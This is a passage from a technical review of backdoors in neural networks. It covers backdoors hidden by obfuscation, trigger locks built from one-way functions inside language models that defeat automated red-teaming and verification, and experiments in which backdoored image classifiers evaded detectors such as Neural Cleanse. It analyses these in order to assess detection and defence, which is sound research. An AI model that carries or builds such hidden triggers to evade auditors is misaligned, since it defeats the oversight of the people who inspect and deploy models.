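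However, the 2001 result rules out, in general, a guarantee that a program reveals no more than its answers. iO guarantees only that two equivalent programs become indistinguishable once obfuscated, which does not ensure that trade secrets or training data stay hidden. Kalavasis and colleagues also point out that obfuscation does not prevent privacy attacks that use only a model's answers, such as working out whether a certain person's record was in the training data. Obfuscation also stops competitors from reusing parts of a network, which a supplier may welcome, but it makes it equally difficult for a customer to adapt the network to new data.

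An auditor might accept an obfuscated network if the supplier also hands over the original. Even with both, the auditor could not tell whether the supplier had added a backdoor, because the proof works for any fixed circuit C, including one that the auditor has on file. If the supplier also disclosed the random choices made while obfuscating, the auditor could repeat the process and compare the files. But the supplier would then have no secrets from the auditor, so the arrangement makes sense only if the network is meant to stay secret from somebody else.

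### How practical iO is in 2026

Nobody can apply iO to a useful neural network today, so refusing obfuscated networks has no downside for now. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build iO from assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded. Schemes of this kind nest several forms of encryption and repeat much of the work for each bit of the input. Buterin puts their running time at more than λ^10, where λ is a security setting of about 100 or 120. At λ = 100, λ^10 is 10^20.

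Researchers have made large parts of this process faster. Most schemes start from functional encryption, in which the holder of a special key can learn one chosen function of an encrypted message and nothing else. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces the step that turns functional encryption into iO with simple matrix products, and estimates that this makes the step at least 2^118 times faster. The step now takes a negligible share of the total time, but the underlying decryption is still so slow that the paper describes iO as far from practical. The scheme also depends on newer assumptions, including all-product LWE, which the paper introduces. Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) calls the scheme's running time "planetary" instead of galactic, and still infeasible.

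Measurements from working code are rare. Machina iO, a team supported by the Ethereum Foundation, has built early versions of such schemes. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A 4-bit input has 16 possible values, so a table with 16 rows would describe the same program. PSE's *Machina iO* roadmap lists obfuscation for at least 64 bits as a goal for 2026, while a single CIFAR-10 picture has 24,576 bits. An image classifier would also need a very large circuit. Even a linear classifier for the small Fashion-MNIST pictures performs 7,840 multiplications, each requiring hundreds of gates.

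Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran into the same limit in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, which presents a signature scheme whose security depends on obfuscating some of its circuits with iO. They found that obfuscation was impractical even with a recent method whose overhead grows only slightly faster than the size of the circuit, so they published the circuits without it.

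Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that heuristic obfuscation might make their backdoor practical. A leading candidate is local mixing, which Buterin describes in *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026). It rewrites a program as a circuit that can run forwards and backwards, adds large numbers of junk gates, and then repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with equivalent ones. No proof links its security to a known hard problem. Its designers hope to gain confidence in it through years of attacks and repairs, as cryptographers did with hash functions, and to speed this up with AI. Buterin calls it a risky bet because many earlier attempts to hide secrets in readable code have failed. Muraleedharan and colleagues report that machine learning has defeated a related method for quantum circuits that also relies on dummy gates and equivalent replacements.

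Unless local mixing turns out to satisfy the definition of iO, an attacker who uses it will have no theorem to rely on, and "undetectable" will again mean only that no known detector has succeeded.

### A lock inside a language model

*Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) describes a backdoor that needs no obfuscation. It uses a one-way function built from the operations of a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. The model applies this function to part of the prompt and compares the result with a value stored in its weights. If they match, the hidden behaviour appears, and otherwise the model answers as usual.

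Websites protect passwords in a similar way. A site stores a password's hash, a fixed-length string computed by a one-way function, instead of the password itself. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they type and checks whether the result matches. Someone who steals the hash still does not know the password. Likewise, an auditor who has every weight of the backdoored model can read the stored value and the function but cannot work backwards to the trigger.

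This defeats automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that make a model misbehave. Such searches usually start from a poor prompt and keep the changes that bring the model closer to the unwanted behaviour. They can often make progress towards a backdoor planted through training, because part of the trigger may produce part of the effect. With a good hash function, changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output, so a prompt that is almost right fails as completely as a random one. The search can only guess, and a 128-bit trigger has far too many possible values for guessing to work.

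Some forms of formal verification face the same difficulty. To prove that no prompt produces the hidden behaviour, a verifier would have to show that no prompt hashes to the stored value. In the backdoored model, the trigger does hash to that value, but the verifier could demonstrate this only by finding the trigger. Draguns and colleagues conclude that a defender with full access to the weights still cannot elicit the behaviour before deployment. In their experiments, the backdoor also withstood the mitigation methods they tried, but those results show only that particular methods failed. The hardness of inverting the one-way function is stronger evidence that no efficient search will find the trigger.

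This protection holds only if the trigger is hard to guess. Three random words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10^12 combinations. An auditor who recognised the hash function in the weights could copy it into an ordinary program and, at a billion guesses per second, try them all in about 17 minutes. At the same rate, searching for five random words would take about 3,000 years on one machine, or three years on a thousand. An auditor who did not recognise the hash function would have to run the entire language model for each guess.

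### Finding the lock without opening it

An unelicitable backdoor can still be detectable. Draguns and colleagues say that their backdoors are not completely undetectable to someone with the weights, though they present evidence that these can be harder to spot than some earlier designs. Hashing takes a long sequence of exact logical operations, which a language model has no ordinary use for. An auditor who knows what to look for can search the weights for such a sequence, and no theorem guarantees that the search will fail.

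An auditor who finds the lock knows that the model treats some prompts specially, but not which prompts or what it does with them. The lock could have a legitimate purpose, since Ngo and colleagues use a similar mechanism for watermarks and user authentication. The auditor can reject the model or ask the supplier for an explanation without first determining whether the purpose is legitimate.

Even if an auditor cannot find the trigger by trying prompts, access to the weights may let them activate the hidden behaviour without it. An auditor can change the numbers inside a network while it runs, and so could make the check for the trigger return a match. If the hidden behaviour is stored unencrypted, it will then appear. To prevent this, the attacker must make the behaviour itself depend on the trigger, as an encrypted file depends on its password.

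### What an inspector and a tester can learn

Undetectability means that an auditor cannot feasibly tell a backdoored network from a clean one, but the auditor may still be able to change the backdoored network's answers. For example, random shifts can flip the output of the cosine network, whether it is backdoored or clean.

Unelicitability is a property of a single network, and it applies whether or not the auditor knows about the backdoor. The obfuscated classifier is both undetectable and unelicitable. If an auditor with the original network could find an input on which the obfuscated one produces a clearly different output, that input would expose the backdoor and contradict the theorem.

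| Backdoor | Inspector who reads the weights | Tester who only runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden in random cosine weights | Cannot tell the weights from honest ones | Can flip answers, but equally well in a clean network |
| Hidden by iO | Sees that the network is obfuscated, but not whether it has a backdoor | Cannot find a triggered input |
| Behind a one-way function, without obfuscation | May find the lock, but cannot compute the trigger from it | Cannot find a triggered input or any other sign of the lock |

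Someone who can only run the model is therefore equally helpless against the last two. Reading the weights helps only against the unobfuscated lock, the only one of the two that an attacker could build into a large language model today.

Using a backdoor can expose it if the model's operator records the input. With a simple password lock, investigators can replay the recorded prompt and watch the hidden behaviour, but so can anyone else who obtains the record. With the obfuscated classifier, investigators can compare a triggered application with its original and see that tiny changes reversed the decision. Because this backdoor is non-replicable, other applicants cannot use the record to trigger it for their own applications.

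## Experiments on implemented backdoors and trained image classifiers

Nobody can yet run the obfuscated backdoor on a useful network, but in 2026 three groups built simpler backdoors and measured how they behave. Collins and colleagues implemented the cosine backdoor, which Goldwasser and colleagues had described but not built. Choudhary and colleagues planted backdoors in the trained image classifiers that the original proofs do not cover. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues did the same in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026).

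### The cosine backdoor in ordinary code

Collins and colleagues tested whether planting this backdoor requires special cryptographic software, and found that NumPy and SciPy, two free Python libraries for numerical work, were enough. The difficult step is drawing first-layer weights whose inner products with the key are close to half-integers. Their first program draws ordinary Gaussian weights and discards those whose inner products aren't close enough, which left about one draw in five in their main experiment. Their second program uses an exact formula for the distribution and discards nothing.

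The main backdoored test network has 64 inputs and 1,200 cosine units, and its key changes 10 of the inputs. It was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a clean network trained on the same data. Adding its key flipped 86.9% of its answers, while a random key flipped 48.9%.

Under the theorem, the trigger should be more reliable than that. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to their tolerance, which let each inner product miss its half-integer by up to 0.1. Over 1,200 units, the errors could add up to more than the original score. When they tightened the tolerance to 0.001, the key flipped at least 99.8% of answers. But the random noise that hides the key has to be about five times smaller than the tolerance, so making the trigger more reliable also reduces the noise and brings the auditor's problem closer to the noiseless version, which is easy.

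Collins and colleagues take the 48.9% figure as a sign that the backdoor responds only to the right key. The figure also fits the estimate that, without the key, a random shift flips about half of the answers.

### Six tests that found nothing

Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests for traces of the backdoor. Two check whether the first-layer weights follow a bell curve, and a third counts directions in which the weights vary too much. The other three compare the outputs of backdoored and clean networks on ordinary inputs. None of the six found a difference at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers repeated two of the tests on ten configurations, in which the key covered between 8% and 50% of the inputs, and again found no difference at that level.

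These results give little evidence about whether other tests could detect the backdoor. Gaussian pancakes would pass a test that uses only variances, or only one weight at a time, even if somebody had a fast algorithm for finding the key. Collins and colleagues tried to check whether their tests were sensitive enough by comparing two clean networks, and again found no difference. That comparison measures false alarms, and to measure sensitivity they would have needed to include a cruder backdoor that the tests could catch.

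They also expected detection to become easier as the key covered more of the inputs, but saw no such trend. A larger key gives the hidden problem more dimensions, which should instead make detection harder.

Collins and colleagues did not implement the reduction from lattice problems, nor did they test further training, defences that add noise to the inputs, or an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers. Their largest network has 128 inputs, and they warn that such sizes have no cryptographic meaning. The study shows that someone with ordinary programming skills can build the backdoor, but its secrecy still depends on the hardness of continuous learning with errors (CLWE).

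### Detectors that reconstruct the trigger

The other two studies tested their backdoors against published detectors, most of which try to reconstruct the trigger. The best known is *Neural Cleanse*, published by Wang, Yao and colleagues in 2019. *Neural Cleanse* describes a face-recognition network that identifies anyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is in the picture. A planted trigger like this acts as a shortcut into one category, so the detector looks for a category that other pictures can enter after an unusually small change.

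For each category, the detector takes the difference between the size of its smallest change and the median size, then divides it by the typical distance from the median. It flags the network if any result exceeds 2. For example, if the median is 100 pixels and the typical distance is 15, a category that needs only 20 pixels scores (100 − 20)/15 = 5.3, so the detector flags the network.

Such methods performed acceptably in more than half the rounds of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). In one round on object detection, a reconstruction method scored 0.96, meaning it rated a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 96% of the time. The report also notes that these methods are slow, need careful tuning and struggle when several triggers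 lead to the same category.

Attackers can also avoid leaving an unusually small trigger. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, and Neural Cleanse gave the two backdoored networks scores of 0.96 and 1.12, well below the alarm level. In *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), the attacker makes the trigger less reliable, which removes the outlier. Some clean networks also have shortcuts that act like triggers. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports tests on versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, in which Neural Cleanse found triggers that worked more than 99% of the time whether or not the model had a backdoor.

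### A signal hidden in added noise

Choudhary and colleagues treat a trained classifier as two parts. The encoder turns a picture into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called features, and a head of one or two layers turns the features into a score for each category. The attack changes only the head, so that the score for the attacker's category rises when the features move in a secret direction. The trigger is a faint change to the picture, at most 24 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, that moves the features in that direction. The features of ordinary pictures overlap little with this direction, so most of those pictures should keep their labels.

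Random noise masks the backdoor's change to the weights, and the clean reference model gets only the noise. Subtracting the original weights leaves the auditor with one vector for each altered unit. Deciding whether these vectors are pure noise or also contain the backdoor signal is the sparse PCA problem. If the head has several layers, the proof replaces clean layers with backdoored ones one at a time and adds up how much each replacement could help the auditor tell the two models apart.

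Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), the larger ResNet-18, and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. They trained each network on CIFAR-10, on house numbers (SVHN), and on 43 types of traffic sign (GTSRB), and repeated every experiment ten times. The table gives the averages in percent.

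| Pictures | Network | Original accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
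| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

The trigger is reliable on CIFAR-10 but erratic on traffic signs, where its success rate had a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points across repetitions. Some of the trigger's success is also unrelated to the backdoor, since it made even the original SVHN ConvNets classify 29% of pictures in the attacker's category.

Further training removed the backdoor from some networks but not others. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the heads on a few hundred clean images for 20 passes. On CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time in the ConvNets and ViTs, while in the SVHN ResNets its success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1%. The CIFAR-10 ConvNets recovered nearly all their lost accuracy after one pass, so a customer might wrongly conclude that the retraining had removed the backdoor.

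They then ran Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN on all 90 backdoored networks and 90 noisy references. UNICORN searches the pixels and the features together.

| Detector | Backdoored networks flagged | Clean references flagged | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 0.21 |

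The overall mean advantage of 0.12 overstates how well Neural Cleanse performed. Choudhary and colleagues averaged the absolute difference between the flagging rates for backdoored and reference networks across the nine configurations, so chance differences in opposite directions did not cancel out. A detector that flagged 30% of networks at random would get a mean advantage of about 0.16 on groups of ten. FeatureRE flagged nearly every ConvNet and no other network. Only UNICORN seems to have detected a real difference between backdoored and reference networks, most clearly in the SVHN ResNets, where it flagged nine of the ten backdoored networks and four of the ten references.

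### Where the experiments depart from the proof

The planted signal must cause most of the accuracy loss, because the references contain the same noise and stay within 0.24 points of the originals, while the backdoored networks lose between 0.2 and 9.1 points. An auditor could therefore test for a backdoor by checking accuracy. The ten SVHN ResNet references average 94.3% with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the ten backdoored versions average 85.2% with a standard deviation of 5.2. These figures imply that none of the references and at least seven of the backdoored networks scored below 93%. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect and rejected anything below 93% would have had an advantage of at least 0.7 on these networks, while none of the three detectors did better than 0.5 in any configuration. The test would be of little use against the ViTs, which lose at most 1.4 points.

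The planted signal is also much stronger than the theorem allows. Let θ be the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise on a single weight. The theorem requires θ to be small compared with

k × √(log d / N),

where d is the number of features, k the number of coordinates in the secret direction and N the number of altered units. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, d = 512, k = 22 and N = 10, so θ has to be well below 17. In the ResNet experiments, θ was between 419 and 1,164 times k, or roughly 9,200 to 25,600.

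At that strength the noise hides very little. The signal added to each altered unit is typically four to seven times as long as the noise vector added to the same unit. An auditor with the original ResNet could subtract its weights from the altered model's and see that the differences nearly all lie along one line, although the theorem is meant to cover this auditor too. To fall within the theorem's limit, the signal would have to be more than 20 times weaker relative to the noise, and none of the nine configurations comes close.

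Choudhary and colleagues answer that θ/k shows no systematic increase with the layer's width, d, which fits a requirement that applies only as d grows. But with ten altered units and θ = 419k, the limit would exceed θ only if log d were above 1.7 million, making d a number with more than 760,000 digits.

The theorem also assumes that the secret direction is random, whereas in the experiments it comes from the search for a good trigger. In the ConvNets, ordinary features overlap with this direction two to three and a half times as much as they would with a random sparse one. Choudhary and colleagues argue that an auditor could not predict the direction because the search gives a different result from each random start. But the auditor has the same encoder and can run the same search, and nobody has proved that this wouldn't produce a useful guess.

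Choudhary and colleagues' claim that the noisy reference network computes the same function as the original on every input also needs qualifying. Their proof assumes that, for nearly all ordinary pictures, the winning category leads the runner-up by a clear margin. This assumption doesn't cover triggered pictures, which are not ordinary. The bound on the effect of the noise also applies only to a picture chosen before the noise is added, but somebody looking for a trigger can study the noisy network first.

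In the experiments, the reference and original networks agreed on between 97.2% and 99.97% of test pictures. Agreement was lowest for the CIFAR-10 ConvNet, where the noise changed about 280 of 10,000 labels. The argument can still hold if a few labels change, provided the noise does not create a backdoor of its own. The evidence on this is reassuring, since the attacker's trigger worked about equally often on the references and the originals, for example 29.0% and 28.6% of the time in the SVHN ConvNets. But the experiments measured only one trigger per network, and the proof does not extend this result to all triggers.

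### Is a noisy network a fair reference?

Even if the signal were much weaker, the theorem would still compare backdoored networks only with noisy ones. Eggen and colleagues object that trained weights with added noise do not occur naturally. They also object that the proof that the signal reaches the output relies on ReLU units, while many modern networks use smoother ones. The second objection matters less, because in the tested ResNets and ViTs the attack alters only the final layer, and the signal passes through no ReLU after that.

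Choudhary and colleagues defend the noisy references on the grounds that a buyer who downloads a model has no record of its random starting weights, the order of its training data or its training settings, and so has no single natural distribution to compare it with. They therefore require a detector to pass every network that behaves like a clean one, including the noisy references. Under this requirement, a detector cannot reliably catch the attack without raising false alarms on those references.

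This is a good argument against a detector that must be right about every possible network, but a buyer cares about false alarms on networks that honest suppliers sell. If one honest supplier in a thousand adds such noise, rejecting every noisy network would catch every attack of this kind and exclude only 0.1% of honest models. The theorem does not establish whether the buyer could recognise the noise.

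The experiments don't settle this either, because Choudhary and colleagues report how often the detectors flagged the noisy references but not the originals. They argue that the results carry over to the originals because the two kinds of network give almost the same answers. That is reasonable for an auditor who uses only the answers, but an auditor who reads the weights can also look for the noise.

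### Directions the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues avoid this objection by comparing their backdoored networks with ordinary trained ones. To distinguish ships from trucks, a network must learn a direction in its features along which the two differ. The researchers find such a direction in a trained network and strengthen the weights along it, so that a faint trigger can shift a ship's features far enough for the network to classify it as a truck. Each backdoor works for one pair of categories. They add an extra layer during training and then merge it into the output layer, so the finished network has the usual architecture.

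The experiments used ResNet-18 and ViT on CIFAR-10 and on three sets of medical images, showing blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples. Across the 16 combinations of network and category pair, the triggers worked on average 93% of the time on the backdoored networks and 53% of the time on the clean ones. In five combinations, they worked at least 80% of the time on the clean networks. When the trigger was meant to make the ViT classify cars as trucks, the backdoor raised the success rate only from 91% to 95%. For one pair of blood cell types, it raised the rate from 0% to 89%.

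The comparison probably overstates how much the backdoor helps, because Eggen and colleagues designed each trigger for the backdoored network and then tried it on the clean one. A trigger designed for the clean network might work better on it. In their criticism of the original cosine backdoor, Bogdanov and colleagues pointed out that without such a comparison, it is difficult to say how much power the key gives its holder.

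Accuracy fell by at most three percentage points in the ViTs and by up to nine in the ResNets, where one model that classifies tissue samples dropped from 93% to 84%. Eggen and colleagues showed with a ResNet trained on blood cells that the size of the drop depends on how much the attacker strengthens the direction.

| Strength of the planted signal | Trigger success | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
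|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.025 | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| 0.1 | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 92.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 80.7% |

An attacker can give this network a reliable trigger without reducing its accuracy, so the accuracy test that works on many of Choudhary and colleagues' ResNets would not detect the backdoor.

### A conjecture about unknown weights

Eggen and colleagues do not prove that their backdoor is undetectable. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are hard to detect because the auditor must find a secret direction among an enormous number of possibilities. In Eggen and colleagues' backdoor, the direction separates two known categories, and they accept that an auditor could estimate it and might also know how strongly the attacker had amplified it. The auditor would then only need to judge whether the weights vary too much in that direction.

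Eggen and colleagues conjecture that for some settings no practical test can make this judgement reliably. Ordinary training also makes weights vary strongly along useful directions, by amounts that differ between networks, and nobody has a formula for the normal range. The difficulty therefore comes from a lack of information about clean networks, not from a known hard computational problem. An auditor could measure the normal range by training a hundred clean networks on the same data. Eggen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the customer lacks the data, computing power or expertise to train clean models. They do not know how weak the signal has to be for the conjecture to hold.

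Someone other than the attacker may also be able to use the backdoor, because the direction is not really secret. An outsider who has the weights and guesses the right pair of categories could estimate the direction and search for a trigger as the attacker does.

### The defences that Eggen and colleagues tried

In all 16 combinations, Neural Cleanse identified the attacker's category in fewer than half of the ten repetitions, which the study counted as a failure. SmoothInv, a detector that reconstructs a trigger from a single picture, produced effective triggers for the attacker's category but also for others, so an auditor could not have told which one was planted.

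Three other defences alter the weights without looking for a backdoor. Pruning removes parts of the network, clipping limits the largest weights, and noise injection adds random numbers to the weights. Eggen and colleagues applied each as strongly as they could while keeping the loss of accuracy to about 5%. Average trigger success fell from 93% to 88% with pruning, 82% with clipping and 83% with noise.

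They conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the network unusable, but their figures contain exceptions. In one blood cell ResNet and one tissue ResNet, clipping removed most of the trigger success that the backdoor had added. In the blood cell network, it reduced trigger success from 90% to 54%, close to the 49% that the same trigger achieved on the clean network, and accuracy fell only from 97% to 96%. In the tissue network, it reduced trigger success from 88% to 35%, compared with 27% on the clean network, and accuracy fell from 87% to 84%.

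### Proof and realism

The three studies differ most in the honest networks they use for comparison and in what they assume about the auditor.

| | Collins and colleagues | Choudhary and colleagues | Eggen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | One layer of random cosines, up to 128 inputs | Trained classifiers for small pictures | Trained classifiers for everyday and medical pictures |
| Clean reference | Honest random weights | Trained weights with added noise | Ordinary trained weights |
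| Undetectability | Proved for large sizes if CLWE is hard | Proved for wide layers if sparse PCA is hard, but only for much weaker signals than those tested | Conjectured |
| Auditor | May know everything except the attacker's random choices | May also have the original weights | Has no clean network and cannot train one |

The proof becomes weaker as the clean reference becomes more realistic. Random weights have a known distribution, and Choudhary and colleagues create another known distribution by adding noise. Eggen and colleagues use neither. They say a proof for their backdoor would probably need a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, which nobody has.

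They doubt that such a proof would matter much in practice, since the general-purpose defences they tried on the weights already fail. But a detector designed for their attack might succeed, and only a proof could rule that out. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin had the same kind of evidence for their hand-made backdoors.

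## How far the hardness assumptions reach at real model sizes

Almost every proof of undetectability relies on a hardness assumption and concerns networks that grow without limit, but a buyer has one network of fixed size. A proof's relevance to that network depends on how likely the assumption is to be true and how hard the underlying problem is at that size.

### Which results depend on which assumption

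The table lists the assumptions from the best supported to the least.

| Assumption | What fails without it | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | The signature, cosine and obfuscated backdoors | The checksum backdoor, and the undetectability of Bogdanov and colleagues' keys |
| Problems on unstructured lattices are hard | The undetectability of the cosine backdoor, and the protection of Bogdanov and colleagues' keys from outsiders | The undetectability of those same keys |
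| Planted clique and sparse PCA are hard | The ReLU backdoor and Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor | All the others |
| The assumptions behind iO hold | The undetectability of Kalavasis and colleagues' backdoor | Its trigger, which is still impossible to find |

One-way functions are the best-supported assumption because the other cryptographic assumptions imply them. For example, if learning with errors (LWE) is hard, then computing LWE samples from a secret is a one-way function. Lattice problems come next because cryptographers have attacked them for decades and the proofs require only that their worst cases be hard, support that planted clique lacks.

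The order of the last two is debatable. Jain, Lin and Sahai's construction of iO depends on several assumptions holding at once. One concerns pairings, which are operations on certain elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer would break it. The construction also requires the underlying problems to resist attackers with much more than polynomial time. Planted clique is a simpler and older assumption, but it gives weaker protection even if it is true.

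### What AI found in 2026

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic tool and were not expected to. Since then, AI models have produced several results that bear on the hardness assumptions.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by an internal version of its model Claude. One gives a quantum algorithm for module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption faster. For a fixed number of structured blocks of size n, it takes about n^(log n) steps, which is called quasi-polynomial time because the exponent grows slowly. CIRG, the group of cryptographers that reviewed the papers, estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of the current standards this way would take far more than 2^1000 operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations, though they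 are still impractical. The new algorithm gains its advantage only as the blocks grow, whereas the standards keep n at 256 and add more blocks.

Both the cosine backdoor and the keys from Bogdanov and colleagues depend on unstructured lattices. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on these, and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system. Martin (2026) writes in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. The evidence that problems on unstructured lattices are hard is therefore somewhat stronger than a year ago.

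In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. Smart (2026) used the result in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* to derive an attack on structured LWE, and extended it to unstructured LWE. ChatGPT wrote the text under Smart's direction. For an encoding of size N, the attack takes about 2^(N/√log N) time, which is below exponential but far above polynomial, so it contradicts none of the backdoor theorems. The attack is also useless in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the underlying algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits.

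A third group of findings is still secret. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company had an unreleased model that had discovered flaws in cryptography on which internet security partly depends. According to their announcement, these flaws do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and have nothing to do with the lattice papers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems or disclosed how serious the damage is.

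Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* reports that researchers in Bochum have found a classical subexponential algorithm for elliptic-curve discrete logarithms, the problem of finding how many times someone added a point on the curve to itself. The algorithm matters less for the curves used in pairings, since subexponential attacks on those already existed. If the Ed25519 signature scheme turned out to be affected, a backdoor built with it might be open to forgery. The attacker could switch to another scheme, because the theorem requires only that some secure signature exists. An attacker who relies on indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) has fewer alternatives.

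None of the published AI findings is an attack on planted clique, sparse PCA or iO itself. This is weak evidence that they are secure. Anthropic reported which lattice attacks its model had failed to improve, but there is no comparable record for these three problems.

### Why a theorem gives no security level

A theorem about efficient auditors doesn't specify the model size at which detection becomes impractical. The proof may also convert a fast auditor into a much slower solver for the hard problem. Suppose an auditor detects a cosine backdoor in 2^40 steps, and the reduction turns it into a lattice algorithm that is d^10 times slower. If the hidden problem has d = 100 dimensions, the lattice algorithm takes about 2^106 steps. Researchers can already find the shortest vectors of 100-dimensional lattices on ordinary computers, so such an algorithm would not be a breakthrough, and the auditor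 could exist without contradicting the hardness assumption.

The planted clique problem shows how large the gap can be. An auditor can always find a detectable clique in quasi-polynomial time by checking every group of vertices slightly larger than the largest natural clique. For N = 10,000, this means checking about 10^80 groups, but another method takes far less computation.

An auditor can find a planted clique of 50 people, half of √N, by picking four people who all know one another and keeping only those who know all four. If the four belong to the clique, this leaves its other 46 members and about 620 other people. The clique is then well above the square root of the group's size, which is about 26, so a standard eigenvalue calculation can find it. About one in 28 million groups of four people who all know one another lies inside the clique. At a twentieth of a second per calculation,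 the search takes about 16 days on one machine.

The conjecture can still be true. If the clique shrinks relative to √N as N grows, the auditor has to guess more and more of its members, and the search time eventually exceeds every polynomial in N. But the number of members to guess grows only logarithmically, and the logarithm is small for a layer with thousands of units.

### When lattice reduction finds the key

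The cosine backdoor has a different weakness at small sizes. The inner product of the key with each unit's weights is a whole number plus a half, plus a small error. The auditor doesn't know the key or the whole numbers, but when there are more units than inputs, the auditor can calculate linear relations among the units' weights. The unknown whole numbers, each with a half added, must nearly satisfy the same relations.

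Many wrong sets of whole numbers also come close by accident. If the noise is much smaller than the error of the best accidental match, the right set corresponds to an unusually short vector in a lattice. The LLL algorithm is guaranteed to find this vector only when the noise is exponentially small in the dimension, but in low dimensions LLL and its slower, stronger successor BKZ work with much more noise.

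Collins and colleagues follow the form of the theorem, setting γ = 2√d and the noise β to a negative power of d, where d is the number of inputs in the key. But for a network with 64 inputs, a 10-input key and a tolerance of 0.001, the usual rules of thumb for lattice reduction suggest that a routine BKZ run in about 200 dimensions would recover the key.

The attacker can add noise, which makes the trigger less reliable, or use a key with more coordinates, which makes the trigger longer. Rounding also adds noise. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers shifts their inner products with a key of length 20 by about 0.004, four times the tolerance in this example. A security estimate therefore has to use the weights as the supplier stores them.

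### A sparse PCA example

Suppose an attacker hides a key of k = 30 coordinates in a ReLU layer with d = 10,000 inputs and t = 2,500 units. Each unit's weights are one sample in the sparse PCA problem, and θ is the extra variance along the key. The table shows how large θ must be for different auditors to detect it reliably. These values are rough because the theory omits constant factors and sometimes a logarithmic factor of √(ln d), which is about 3 here.

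| Auditor | Formula | Without the logarithm | With the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | √(k/t) | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Best known efficient methods | k/√t | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary PCA | √(d/t) | 2 | No such factor |

Under the interpretation least favourable to the attacker, the hardness assumption matters only when θ is between about 0.33 and 0.6. Above 0.6, a known method may find the spike. Below 0.33, even unlimited computation cannot reliably detect it, so the attacker needs no hardness assumption. But a smaller θ requires a longer trigger, whose minimum length of 1/θ rises from 1.7 at θ = 0.6 to 3 at θ = 0.33.

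Applying the same logarithmic factor to both limits would widen the range to between 0.33 and 1.8, but the missing constants could also eliminate it. If the key's entries are equal in size, there are about 10^96 possible keys, counting their signs. In an honest layer, the largest variance among all these candidate directions would be about 1.7 by chance. A simple exhaustive search would therefore detect a real spike only when θ is above about 0.7, which is higher than the table's 0.6 for efficient methods.

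Checking one coordinate at a time works only when θ is above about 3.3, because the largest of 10,000 honest variances is about 1.11. That is worse than ordinary PCA. Better methods combine weak evidence from many coordinates, but the only way to learn how well they work at this size is to run them.

An auditor who needs only a small advantage can ignore all these limits. At θ = 0.6, the sum-of-squares test has an advantage of about 0.08 on one model. If the supplier delivered about 240 independently made models, either all clean or all backdoored, the auditor could use the test to tell which, with a 5% error rate.

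### Where Choudhary and colleagues' assumption is false

Choudhary and colleagues assume that detection is hard whenever k = d^α for some α up to 1/2 and θ is small compared with k√(log d/t). When k = √d, this limit becomes

√(d/t) × √(log d),

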